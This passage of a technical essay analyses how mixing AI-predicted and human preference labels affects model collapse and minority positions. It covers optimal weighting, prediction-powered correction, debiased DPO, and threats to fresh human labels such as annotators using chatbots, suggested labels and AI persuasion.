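The same paper works out how much weight real data should get when each round brings a fresh batch. In every round, the developer collects n real samples, draws m synthetic samples from the previous model, and discards everything older. The new estimate gives a weight w to the real samples and 1 − w to the synthetic ones. Let r be n/m, V the variance of a single sample, and E the current expected squared error. The next error is

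(1 − w)²E + [w² + (1 − w)²r] × V/n

The term with E is what survives of the old model's error, and the rest is new random error from both sets of samples. The long-run error is smallest when

w² + rw = r

With equal numbers of real and synthetic samples, r is 1 and w is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The table applies the formula to other human shares. A long-run error of 1 equals the error the developer would get from one round's real data alone.

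| Human share | Best weight on real data | Error at the best weight | Error if every sample counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

When half the data are real, the exact weighting matters little. Weighting every sample equally gives an error only slightly above the optimum, and giving the real data any total weight above about one third is better than discarding the synthetic data. Weighting matters much more when real data are scarce. At a human share of 10 percent, each real sample should count about 3.5 times as much as a synthetic one, which cuts the error nearly in half compared with equal weighting.

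Synthetic data help here because the developer has discarded the old real data, and the previous model is the only remaining summary of them. A developer might have to do this because of privacy rules, among other reasons, according to He and colleagues. If the developer can keep all the real data, the error keeps falling over successive rounds instead of stopping at the levels in the table. Many developers can keep their old preference labels, so they may never face this exact problem.

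The result also assumes that the sources are known, that every batch comes from the same population, that the model can represent the truth, and that synthetic samples are fair draws from the model. In the simple model, this means k is 1. If k is instead 0.8, a weight of 0.618 leaves the family's side at 8.9 percent. If the predictor always picks the majority answer, the same weight leaves it at 6.2 percent.

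*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2026) extends the theory to linear models with more coefficients than training examples. In every round, each item gets a fresh real label and a predicted one, and the model trains on their weighted average. For interpolation, which fits the training labels exactly with the smallest possible coefficients, the best weight on the real labels is again 0.618. Letting the weight vary from round to round barely helps. The optimal weights start at 1, fall to 0.667 and then 0.625, and stay very close to 0.618 after that.

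For ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, the best weight always lies between 0.5 and 1 in the cases analyzed. These cases use equal numbers of real and predicted labels, so the result is consistent with the smaller weights in the table. The best weight approaches 0.618 as the penalty disappears and 1 as the penalty becomes very strong. It comes close to 0.5 only when the labels are very noisy.

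The penalty introduces a bias that looks harmless but can build up in a loop. It pulls the model's predictions slightly toward zero, and when those predictions become labels, the penalty pulls them toward zero again. In the formula for the long-run systematic error, a penalty of λ appears as λ/w, where w is the weight given to real labels. If real labels get half the weight, the long-run systematic error is therefore that of a penalty twice as strong as the developer chose.

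Garg and colleagues also consider a developer who reuses the original real labels every round. For interpolation, the part of the error due to noise is then proportional to 1/(w(2 − w)), which is smallest when w is 1, so adding predicted labels on the same items only does harm. Weighting the two kinds of label equally raises the noise error by a third.

### When the predictor follows the wrong rule

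These results mostly concern errors that begin as chance. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study synthetic labels that follow a different rule from the real ones. Their model is a linear regression with d coefficients, trained on n examples with label noise σ². A fraction q of the examples have labels from the wrong rule, and c² is the average squared gap between the two rules. When n is much larger than d, the error is approximately

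σ²d/n + q²c²

More data shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. The same is true of a simple average. If a fraction q of the labels are too low by c, the average is too low by qc, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't reduce that error.

The paper stresses that as little as 1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving with scale. That is correct, but at that share the floor on the error is only one ten-thousandth of c². If c² equals σ², the floor exceeds the chance error only with more than 10,000 examples per coefficient. When half the data are synthetic, this happens at roughly four examples per coefficient.

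Reweighting doesn't remove the error floor either. Any fixed weight on the synthetic data leaves some error, so the best weight falls toward zero as the data grow. As predicted, Dohmatob and colleagues found that small neural networks trained on handwritten digits stopped improving unless the synthetic share was close to zero. In an experiment with GPT-2 and simple stories, moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed improvement, and the researchers expected a plateau later.

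Later work changed the setting more than it refuted the result. In the loops with the golden-ratio weight, synthetic data come from a model fitted in the previous round, so better human data also improve the next round's synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the wrong rule doesn't depend on the real data collected. That better describes an outside judge model that brings the same leaning from pretraining into every round. If such a judge gives the family's side 2 percent of its labels and people supply 30 percent of all labels, that side gets 4.4 percent of the total. Collecting ten times as many labels in the same proportions wouldn't change that share.

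A real predictor is likely to have both kinds of error, and then the best weight depends on the absolute number of human labels. With k = 0.8, equal numbers of human and predicted labels, and a weight of 0.618, the family's side settles 1.1 points too low. This bias hardly matters with 20 human labels per round, because adding the predicted labels still reduces the typical error from 6.7 points to about 5. With 1,000 human labels, adding them increases the typical error from 0.9 points to 1.3. The predicted labels stop being useful at about 340 human labels per round. A developer with plenty of human labels on a question should therefore give the predictor less weight, unless the developer can remove the bias instead of diluting it.

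### Knowing which labels are human

A developer can only weight human labels separately if it knows which ones they are. Kanabar and Gastpar analyze how much error results when it doesn't. In their setting, each sample in a round is real with probability α and otherwise comes from the previous estimate. The developer knows α but not the source of any particular sample. Their minimax bounds describe the smallest worst-case error that any method could achieve.

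Unmarked samples are less informative because the developer has to undo the mixing. The developer sees a blend of the real split and the previous estimate, so it has to subtract the estimate's part and divide what remains by α. Dividing by α multiplies the random error by 1/α and its variance by 1/α². So n unmarked samples are as informative as on the order of nα² real ones, although the batch contains nα. If 1 percent of a batch of 100,000 labels are human, a developer with records of which ones are human has 1,000 human labels to work with, while for a developer without those records the whole batch is as informative as about 10.

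If the human share α never drops below some fixed minimum, the estimates don't collapse, and their error stays within a constant factor of what would be possible with full records of each label's source. That factor could still be large, for example 100. If α falls toward zero as synthetic data replace human labels, the gap can grow without limit. Recording the source of each label takes little effort and may help more than a modest increase in the human share.

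### Two working examples

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of human labels in the training data can differ greatly from their weight in training. Its method trains personalized reward models, which can score the same answer differently for different users. On HelpSteer2, each simulated user in the training group has 50 labeled comparisons, built from human ratings, and all users share a pool of 50,000 unlabeled answers. The method uses the model to predict which of these answers each user would like, keeps the high-confidence predictions as labels, and trains the model again on these and the original labels.

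Human labels get 60 to 80 percent of the weight in the main loss, depending on the dataset. A typical training step uses four human-labeled comparisons per user and up to 16 predicted labels. When a step uses all 16, only a fifth of its labels are human, but at a weight of 70 percent each human label counts about nine times as much as a predicted one. All human labels are kept from the start.

Adding predicted labels raised accuracy for these users by 0.5 to 1.8 points across two settings on HelpSteer2 and two on a dataset of Reddit summaries. When the researchers removed a small term that makes scores comparable between different questions, with the weights unchanged, adding predicted labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Whether the predictions helped depended on their quality. In another experiment, the gain shrank from 3.2 to 0.7 points when all the unlabeled answers came from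 models that were absent from the labeled data. Any developer will face this situation when a new assistant starts writing the answers.

PerSPL's gains don't contradict the finding that predicted labels don't help when human labels are retained, because that finding concerned predicted labels on the same items as the human labels, whereas PerSPL predicts labels for answers its users never judged. PerSPL also measures success by accuracy for each user, not by whether minority positions survive. Separate predictions for each user could preserve the view of someone who sides with the family, but only if that person's 50 comparisons reveal it.

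*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses retained human labels to train image generators. It starts with 50,000 human-labeled pairs, about 6 percent of the available dataset. In each round, the generator makes eight images per prompt, ranks them with a score derived from its own training, and pairs the best with the worst. *SAIL* then mixes these pairs with the original human-labeled pairs at a stated ratio of 0.25, which could mean that human-labeled pairs make up a quarter or a fifth of the mix.

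For the smaller of two generators, an automatic estimate of human preference rose from 0.07 to 0.23 over three rounds, compared with 0.21 for a model trained on about 800,000 human-labeled pairs. This is decent evidence that a low share of old human labels can support a few rounds of improvement in image quality. It is weak evidence about narrowing, because these scores don't measure how varied the images or preferences are. The generator also labels each pair with its more likely winner, so its k is 0 in the simple model.

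### From generated data to predicted labels

Some of the theory applies to labels fairly directly. He and colleagues' results cover logistic regression, where the synthetic data are predicted yes-or-no responses and the formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. The work on ridge regression and interpolation deals only with predicted labels, although these are numbers instead of choices. Labels are safer than generated data in one respect. An image generator can stop producing a rare kind of picture, but the prognosis question remains in the pool of items, so people can always judge it again.

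The main difficulty is that real pipelines break the theorems' assumptions, usually in a way that hurts minority positions. The golden-ratio theorems assume predictors that reproduce the spread of human labels, including the noise, but most labeling models output only their top choice. The theorems for interpolation and ridge regression also assume that every item has both a human and a predicted label, whereas in practice people label some items and models label the rest. Garg and colleagues analyzed that arrangement for interpolation, with new items each round and all labels pooled, and found that collapse was unavoidable for some ranges of model size relative to data.

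Human labels are also unevenly spread. A developer that sends the most evenly divided questions to people may have a human share of 30 percent overall and almost none on the prognosis question. Suppose k is 0.8 and, in a set of questions like that one, half have a human share of 60 percent and the other half have none. The minority positions settle at 8.8 percent on the first half and disappear from the second, for an average of 4.4 percent. If every question had a human share of 30 percent, they would settle at 6.8 percent. The human share therefore matters for each kind of question, and an overall figure can hide the fact that some kinds have no human labels.

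Finally, nearly all of these results come from minimizing average squared error, which is a poor measure of whether rare positions survive. Erasing a position held by 1 percent of people changes its share by 0.01 and adds only 0.0001 to the squared error, so a weight that minimizes this error can still let the position disappear.

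## Using human labels to correct predicted ones

A developer can use human labels to measure the bias in a model's labels and subtract it, whereas mixing human labels with predicted ones only dilutes the bias. People and the model label the same random sample of items, and the average difference between their labels is an estimate of the model's average error on the remaining items.

Correcting predicted labels with human ones is usually called prediction-powered inference, a name Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, but the idea is older. Survey statisticians know the same formula as the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *No Free Lunch*.

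### The corrected estimate

Suppose a developer has a large pool of items like the prognosis question, each with one answer that sides with the family, and assigns each item to one annotator. A model predicts the annotator's label from that person's earlier labels. Over 10,000 items, the predictions side with the family 4 percent of the time. The developer then draws another 500 items at random from the same pool and collects both human and predicted labels for them. On these items, annotators side with the family 10 percent of the time and the predictions do so 5 percent of the time. The predictions are about 5 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 4 + 5, or 9 percent. Pooling the 500 human labels and 10,000 predicted ones with equal weight would have given 4.3 percent.

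Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give a general version, which they apply to human scores of machine translations. Let H be people's average on the sample, m the model's average on the same sample, and M the model's average on the large set. The estimate is

H + λ(M − m)

where the tuning parameter λ sets how much the predictions count. At λ = 0 the developer ignores them and uses the human labels alone. At λ = 1 the formula gives the simple correction above, 10 + (4 − 5).

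The estimate is unbiased however wrong the model's labels are. Because the developer chose the sample at random, those labels have the same expected average on the sample as on the large set. So M − m averages out to zero, and for any λ fixed in advance, the estimate has the same expected value as H, an ordinary unbiased average of human labels. The predictions only help to correct for an unlucky draw. Here the model labels a larger share of the sample than of the large set as siding with the family, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many such cases and that 10 percent is a little high.

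In the earlier example with a human share of 10 percent, mixing reduced the family's side from 10 percent of labels to 3.6 percent. The corrected estimate stays centered on 10 percent however far the predictor drifts, as long as every round has a new random sample of human labels. Drift makes the estimate less precise, but the error doesn't build up from round to round.

The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the model and the annotator disagree. Suppose the model is always right when it predicts that someone takes the minority position and sides with the family. Then the two disagree only on the 5 percent of sample items where the model missed that position. The standard error of the corrected estimate is about 1.0 percentage point, compared with 1.3 for the 500 human labels alone. Matching that precision with only human labels would take roughly 900 labels, or about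 830 if the true share is 9 percent.

Now suppose that half of the model's predictions for the family's side are wrong. The averages are the same, so the simple correction still gives 9 percent, but it is now only as precise as 450 human labels, and the developer would have done better to use the human labels alone. Setting λ to 0.4 makes the estimate as precise as about 550 human labels. This tuned version, called PPI++, calculates λ from the data by dividing the covariance between human and predicted labels by the variance of the predicted ones, with a small adjustment for the size of the large set.

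### How many human labels it saves

When predictions are plentiful and λ is at its best value, the fraction of human labels saved is approximately the squared correlation between the predictions and the human labels. Gao and colleagues use this to rank automatic metrics. A metric with a squared correlation of 0.4 gives the same precision with about 40 percent fewer human labels. In the example above, the squared correlation is 0.47 for the model that never invents the position and 0.09 for the one that is wrong half the time. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, because a negative λ corrects for a model that is reliably backwards.

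On value questions, the correlation may be low however good the model is, because most labeling models have no information about the annotator. If every item in the pool splits people 90 to 10, nothing in the items predicts who will side with the family, so the correlation is zero and the method saves no labels. If half the items split 80 to 20 and the other half are unanimous, even a model that predicts every item's exact split saves only 11 percent of the labels. The savings come from differences between items or from information about the annotators.

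The extreme case is a model that always picks answer A. Both of its averages are zero, so the estimate is the 10 percent that people gave. The correction has protected the minority position, but the estimate is no more precise than one from the 500 human labels alone.

The savings are also limited when a developer uses one model to judge another. Mani and colleagues cite work by Dorner and colleagues on the most the method can save even when λ is exactly right. A simple case shows how a limit of one half arises. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new reward model matches human labels, and uses the old reward model in place of people. The old model is right more often than not, but no more accurate than the new one. The developer counts the new model as wrong whenever the two disagree.

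In the best case, the two models never make a mistake on the same item, so comparing them catches every mistake by the new model. But the old model makes at least as many mistakes, and each of those also looks like a mistake by the new model, so at least half of the apparent mistakes are false alarms. If the new model matches people on a fraction a of items, the squared correlation is at most 1 − 1/(2a). This bound is 0.44 when a is 0.9, and it never exceeds 0.5. A labeling loop is often in this position, because the judge is usually an earlier version of the model it judges.

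Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, show that predictions can be useful even when their overall correlation with the true values is low. In their example, the true values rise steadily with some feature of the items, while the predictions fall and then rise again. The two halves cancel, so the overall correlation and the best λ are both zero. If the developer uses predictions only from the half where they rise, the variance of the estimate falls by up to 16 percent. The estimate stays unbiased because the developer applies the same filter to the sample and the large set.

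Something similar could happen with value labels. A model might accurately predict who sides with families on questions about dying patients but get it backwards on questions about teenagers. But the developer would have to discover this from the same limited supply of human labels.

### Correcting the training loss

If a model is trained on labels that give a position 4 percent support, finding out that the real figure is 9 percent doesn't change what the model learns. The correction has to be part of the training loss. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains an assistant directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

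DPO's loss depends on a margin, d, which is how much more the assistant favors the first answer over the second than its starting version did, measured in log-probabilities. If the label prefers the first answer, the loss is −log σ(βd), and if it prefers the second, −log σ(−βd). Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, and β is a constant that controls how far the assistant may move from its starting version. Debiased DPO then works as follows:

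1. Compute the average loss on the N comparisons that only an AI judge has labeled.
2. Have the judge label the n human-labeled comparisons as well, and compute the loss on each one twice, once with the judge's label and once with the person's.
3. Take the difference between the two losses, which is the error from using the judge's label on that comparison.
4. Multiply each difference by a weight, w, in case the two sets contain different kinds of answers.
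5. Subtract the average weighted difference from the loss in step 1.

As a formula, with ℓ for the loss on one comparison, this is

(1/N) Σ ℓ(judge's label) − (1/n) Σ w[ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)]

If a judge always picks answer A on the prognosis question, its loss is ℓ(A). People disagree with it 10 percent of the time, so with equal weights the expected correction is 0.1[ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)]. Subtracting this leaves 0.9ℓ(A) + 0.1ℓ(B), the same loss as if people had labeled everything and split 90 to 10. The correction therefore restores the minority position that the judge left out, at least on average and on questions that people have labeled.

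The weight w adjusts for human labels from an older or outside dataset, whose answers a different model wrote. It is the product of two ratios, one for each answer in a comparison. Each ratio is the answer's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labeled set, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labeled set. In principle this makes the human-labeled set representative, but the ratios could become extreme because an answer's probability is a product over all its words. If both answers have 200 words and each word is 2 percent more likely under the first model, each ratio is about 50 and w is over 2,700. A few comparisons would then dominate the correction. The main experiments drew both sets from the same pool, so they didn't test this.

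Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting assistant falls short of the best one. The part due to the human labels shrinks in proportion to the square root of ν/n, where ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and n is the number of human labels. So at a disagreement rate of 10 percent, 500 human labels reduce this part of the bound as much as 5,000 would without the judge. They describe a small ν as a mild assumption in practice when developers have trained the judge on good human data. That is optimistic for value questions on which people are divided, since a judge that gives one label per item must disagree with at least the minority. If people are evenly split, ν can't go below one half.

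The team took datasets with known labels, flipped 40 percent of the labels at random to imitate a bad AI judge, and restored the true labels for a fifth of the comparisons. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained assistant's answer to the starting model's (for film reviews) or to a reference answer (for the other tasks).

| Task | Naive mixing | Corrected | All true labels |
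|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summarizing posts | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, with a weak model as judge instead of flips | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

These are large gains over naive mixing, but we can learn little from them about minority positions. Random flips turn a 90–10 split into 58–42, which makes the minority look bigger, whereas narrowing would make it look smaller. The last row is more realistic, because a small language model supplied the bad labels and its mistakes weren't random. There the correction closed about 60 percent of the gap between naive mixing and all true labels, compared with 77 to 92 percent in the other rows. The "true" labels in that row came from a larger model, as did those for film reviews. The correction also wasn't compared with training an assistant only on the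 fifth of the labels that were correct, so the results don't show whether the predicted labels helped or the correction merely stopped them from doing harm.

The same paper's second method estimates how often people would prefer the assistant's answers to those of its starting version, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. It also beat naive mixing, though by less than the first method did. On summaries it won 71.7 percent of comparisons, against 66.2 percent for naive mixing. Giving the human labels extra weight on top of the correction raised this to 77.6 percent.

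Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) include the missing comparison in *DeDPO*, though for image generators. They kept human labels on 1,250 pairs of images, used a vision-language model to label another 3,750, and scored the results with automatic measures of quality.

| PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference | Human quarter alone | Naive mixing | Corrected | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
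| Smaller generator, first dataset | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| Larger generator, first dataset | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| Smaller generator, second dataset | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| Larger generator, second dataset | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

The corrected version beat the human quarter alone every time, but some of the differences are tiny. Another test used a much worse judge that agreed with people only about half the time, so its labels should add nothing to the human ones. They added nothing in three of the four settings, but in the first the score rose to 21.90, almost exactly as much as with the good judge. So gains of this size can come from something other than the information in the predicted labels, such as chance or the extra images.

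A clearer result came from adding more predicted labels while keeping the number of human labels fixed at about 1,200. With naive mixing, the score peaked at 8,000 predicted labels and was lower at 98,000, while with the correction it stayed roughly level, as expected if naive mixing leaves a bias that more data can't remove.

*DeDPO* also shows how the correction changes each item's training target. An item without a human label keeps its predicted label as the target. For an item with a human label, the predicted label is subtracted from the human one, and the difference is multiplied by the ratio of all items to human-labeled items. The result is added to the predicted label to give the target. If people labeled a quarter of the items, a predicted label of 0 and a human label of 1 give a target of 4. Because the model's probability can't exceed 1, the loss keeps falling as the model's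 margin on that item grows, and a flexible model could overfit to the few items where people disagreed with the judge.

The correction applies to items people haven't labeled only if the model generalizes. If people label one question about a dying patient and side with the family, the model may treat similar questions differently. But a question with a predicted label of 99 to 1 keeps that label if nobody labels a question like it.

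### Samples that are small, reused or not random

With few human labels, tuning λ can make the estimate worse than using the human labels alone, because the developer has to use the same labels to estimate both the answer and how much to trust the model. Mani and colleagues show that, for data that follow a bell curve and an unlimited supply of predictions, the tuned estimate beats the human labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.04 for 500.

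A useless predictor makes the estimate only modestly worse. False confidence is a bigger danger. The standard formula treats λ as known, so it always gives a narrower margin of error than the human labels alone would, even when the estimate is worse. In a test on protein structure data, with 20 true labels and a correlation of 0.81, the intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than intervals from the true labels alone.

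The remedy is cross-fitting, in which the developer divides the human labels in half, chooses λ on one half and makes the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This makes the margins of error more accurate, but raises the correlation needed with 20 labels from 0.24 to 0.35.

Small samples are a bigger problem for rare positions, because a batch of 20 human labels may contain no examples of one. The tuning formula then sets λ to zero, and the estimated share for that position is zero whatever the model predicts. The simple correction can even produce a negative share. If the model assigns a position to 4 percent of the large set and 10 percent of the sample, but people assign it to 5 percent of the sample, the estimate is 4 + (5 − 10) = −1 percent.

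A labeling loop adds another problem, because developers train predictors on human labels. Pham and colleagues warn that if the predictor was trained on the same labels used to compute the correction, the correction will shrink toward zero. A predictor that has memorized its 500 human labels has no measured error on them, so its 4 percent error on new items goes uncorrected. The developer has to keep the correction labels out of the predictor's training data, or use a judge that wasn't trained on them. This is easy in the first round but harder later, when the predictor may have been trained on human labels from every earlier round.

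The method also depends on random sampling. Suppose a developer sends people only the items on which the reward model has low confidence, and the model understates the family's side by 2 points on those items and by 8 on the ones where it has high confidence. If the pool is half of each, the right correction is 5 points, but the developer will add only 2. A developer who records each item's chance of selection can reweight the sample to match the pool, though the estimate will be less precise. Reweighting can't account for items that had no chance of selection. The pipelines that send people only hard or evenly divided questions therefore can't use their existing human labels to correct the predicted ones unless they add a small random sample.

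### Averages, distributions and groups

Correcting the average doesn't correct the individual labels. In the worked example, the developer learns that about 500 of the model's 10,000 labels should favor the family but don't, without learning which 500. Randomly choosing which labels to switch would correct the total but misrepresent what people disagree about.

Errors can also cancel out in the average. Suppose the model understates the family's side by 5 points on questions about dying patients and overstates it by 5 on questions about children, with equal numbers of each. The average error is zero, so the developer subtracts nothing, and the predicted labels for both kinds of question stay wrong.

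*QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) extends the correction from overall averages to measures of part of a distribution, such as the average of the highest tenth or the middle half. The formula has the same form. The developer computes the chosen quantity from the human labels, then adds λ times the difference between its values in the large and small sets of predictions. The result is unbiased only in the limit of large samples, because these quantities, unlike a simple average, require sorting the data.

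In one test, Deng and colleagues combined 100 to 1,000 real opinion-survey answers with 2,000 predicted by Llama 3.1 70B, put them all on a scale from 0 to 1, and estimated the average of the middle half. The combination was more accurate than either source alone, and the real answers alone were competitive only when there were about 1,000 of them. This is a gain on value-like data, but the middle half leaves out the ends of the scale, where many minority positions are. The tests of extremes used data on gene activity and on the quality or toxicity of chatbot outputs, and in the chatbot tests a large model supplied the "observed" labels.

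*QuEst* also needs graded answers. If each label is only A or B, the only unknown is the share of As, which the ordinary correction already estimates. A developer could apply *QuEst* to the share of people who side with the family on each item, to estimate how many items are badly divided. But that would take several human labels per item, and many pipelines collect only one. Even with several, the method would describe how those shares are spread across items but wouldn't correct any particular label.

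Estimates for small groups have a similar problem. A random sample of 500 labels contains about 20 from a group that makes up 4 percent of annotators. Even with the model that has no false positives, a corrected estimate for that group has a standard error of about 5 points, which is too large to distinguish 9 percent support from 4. Applying one shared correction to every group instead gives biased group estimates whenever the model's errors differ between groups. If the model is 8 points too low for one group and 2 too low for another of the same size, a shared correction of 5 leaves the first group 3 points too low and the second 3 too high.

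In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) try to borrow information across tasks without this bias. A task can be a group, a question or a model under test. For each task, they use the human labels from all the other tasks to learn a curve that converts the model's scores into better predictions of human judgments. They then correct the converted scores with the task's own random sample of human labels. If the curve is wrong for that task, the estimate loses precision but doesn't become biased in large samples.

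They tested the method on human ratings of how much chatbots' answers to election questions differed when the prompt described a different kind of user. With GPT-5 mini as the predictor, borrowing across tasks gave narrower margins of error. But Emmenegger and colleagues prove that in large samples, stretching or shifting the scores adds nothing to what tuning λ already achieves, so the curve that converts them helps only if it is nonlinear. A model might, for example, give scores of 0.5 and 0.7 to answers that people rate alike, and 0.9 to ones they rate much higher. Labels that only say A or B can't benefit, because any conversion of two values is a stretch and a shift. A developer who wants to use this method therefore has to keep the model's probabilities.

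Li and Ignatiadis (2025) instead add shrinkage to the choice of λ across many tasks, pulling noisy separate estimates toward a common value. This usually lowers the total error, but it can move the estimate furthest for a small group whose views really are unusual. Either kind of borrowing works best as a supplement to labels from the group itself, which requires recruiting enough of its members.

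## What makes a human label fresh

Pipelines can mix in human labels or use them to correct predicted ones. Both methods assume that a label marked "human" shows what a person thinks now, so a *fresh human label* has to be recent and independent of the model in training. Only the judgment has to be independent, so a label can still be fresh when a person chooses between answers that the model wrote.

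The definition requires a label to be both recent and independent. A label is not independent if the annotator pastes the prognosis question into a chatbot, sees the model's suggested label before choosing, or comes to the task after months of using the assistant. If another annotator judged the question carefully and without help, but did so three years ago, that label is independent but too old. These four cases defeat different safeguards.

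### Annotators who ask a chatbot

If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better and submits its choice, the developer gets a predicted label marked as human, and the human share is lower than it looks. Suppose people appear to supply 30 percent of labels, but three in ten of those come from a chatbot that always picks answer A (telling the patient). With the shrink factor of 0.8 from the earlier table, the family's side settles at 4.8 percent of labels instead of 6.8 percent. Statistical correction also fails, because the family's side gets 7 percent of the supposedly human labels instead of 10 percent, and the corrected estimate centers on 7 percent.

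A label from another company's chatbot doesn't come from the model in training, but it still isn't a person's judgment. Elle found that reward models tend to be closest to the same groups, which suggests that a different model may also have similar leanings.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave a summarization task to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small jobs. Using keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers used a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a study in which 34 percent of participants on Prolific, another recruitment platform, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. In their own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online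 said they had noticed some written by a model.

These figures all concern written text, where a chatbot saves the most effort. A preference label can be a single click, and a careless annotator can guess faster than they can paste a question and two answers into a chatbot. Vendors' annotators may also behave differently from workers on these platforms. So the rates of chatbot use for preference labels could be much lower, but they are harder to measure because a click leaves no text to examine.

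Software can also complete a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8 percent of trials of standard attention checks, so passing them no longer shows that a person answered. Researchers disagree about whether such respondents are common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from MTurk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't examine its detection tool.

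Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* and checked them on 211 people who took the survey in person. Only 2.4 percent of these people failed any of the five most effective tests. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 percent on Prolific, which was not significantly higher than in person, to 41 percent on a service that recruits from MTurk. The best single test was based on typing patterns, so a pipeline that collects only clicks can't use it.

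These tests may miss people who get help from a chatbot but fill in the survey themselves. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026) argue that researchers should distinguish this help from full automation, which is much harder to carry out on a managed platform. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, but the distinction is sound. Chatbot help seems the more likely problem for value labels because it takes no technical skill.

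### Annotators who see a suggested label

Some pipelines show annotators the model's label and ask them to confirm or change it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The annotators marked which themes appeared in quotes from community discussions in New York and Boston, on topics such as vaccines and housing. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, and others saw none.

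Annotators often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They also felt more confident, but they didn't work faster. On the New York quotes, they averaged 54 seconds per item without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because the researchers also asked them to rate the suggestions. The models' measured performance rose significantly when Schroeder and colleagues evaluated them against the assisted labels. Finding themes in a quote is subjective, like making a value judgment, and people often disagree about it.

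Suggested labels therefore defeat the purpose of a *calibration set*, the human-labeled items that a developer keeps out of training and uses to check predictions. The model looks accurate because its predictions influenced the labels used to check it. Suggested labels also weaken statistical correction. In the earlier worked example, the measured error was 5 points and the corrected estimate was 9 percent. Suppose the model's only errors are cases where it missed the family's side, and that annotators who see its predictions leave half of those errors uncorrected. They now side with the family 7.5 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, so the measured error falls to 2.5 points and the corrected estimate to 6.5 percent.

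### People whose views a model has shaped

An assistant may influence the labels of an annotator who has used it for months, even when the annotator labels honestly and without help. If a year of use lowers the share of people who side with the family from 10 to 7 percent, new labels will correctly show 7 percent. Collecting more labels from the same groups won't reveal the change, and a predictor that gives 7 percent will be accurate on a calibration set of new labels.

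AI can change people's stated views in the short run. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. Right after the conversation, AI had moved people 12.9 points more than a neutral chat did. Five to ten months later, the difference was 1.9 points. The human persuaders' initial effect was 7.3 points, and it was no longer detectable at the follow-up.

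A single conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, had a small but measurable effect. These systems were told to persuade. An ordinary assistant isn't, but its users may have hundreds of conversations with it. The experiment doesn't show whether small effects add up over that many conversations or fade between them.

Tools can also influence people without being designed to persuade them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people's opinions shifted after AI helped them write. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "residual spillover" for the effect of earlier exposure on later unaided answers, and cites evidence that brief use of a language model can reduce the variety of people's ideas.

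Qiu and colleagues present a mathematical model in which users and an AI system influence each other while estimating an unknown quantity. The AI learns from the users' beliefs and reports a combined belief back to them. Each user treats this report as independent evidence, but it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own opinion twice. The AI then learns from the resulting overconfident beliefs.

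Let N − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's. If

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

the group's beliefs fail to converge on the truth, however much evidence its members gather. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The condition is less easily met than this suggests, because people and models may give less weight to each source as the group grows. The prognosis question may also have no true answer to miss. But the double counting could still make people more certain of a shared view than their own reasons justify.

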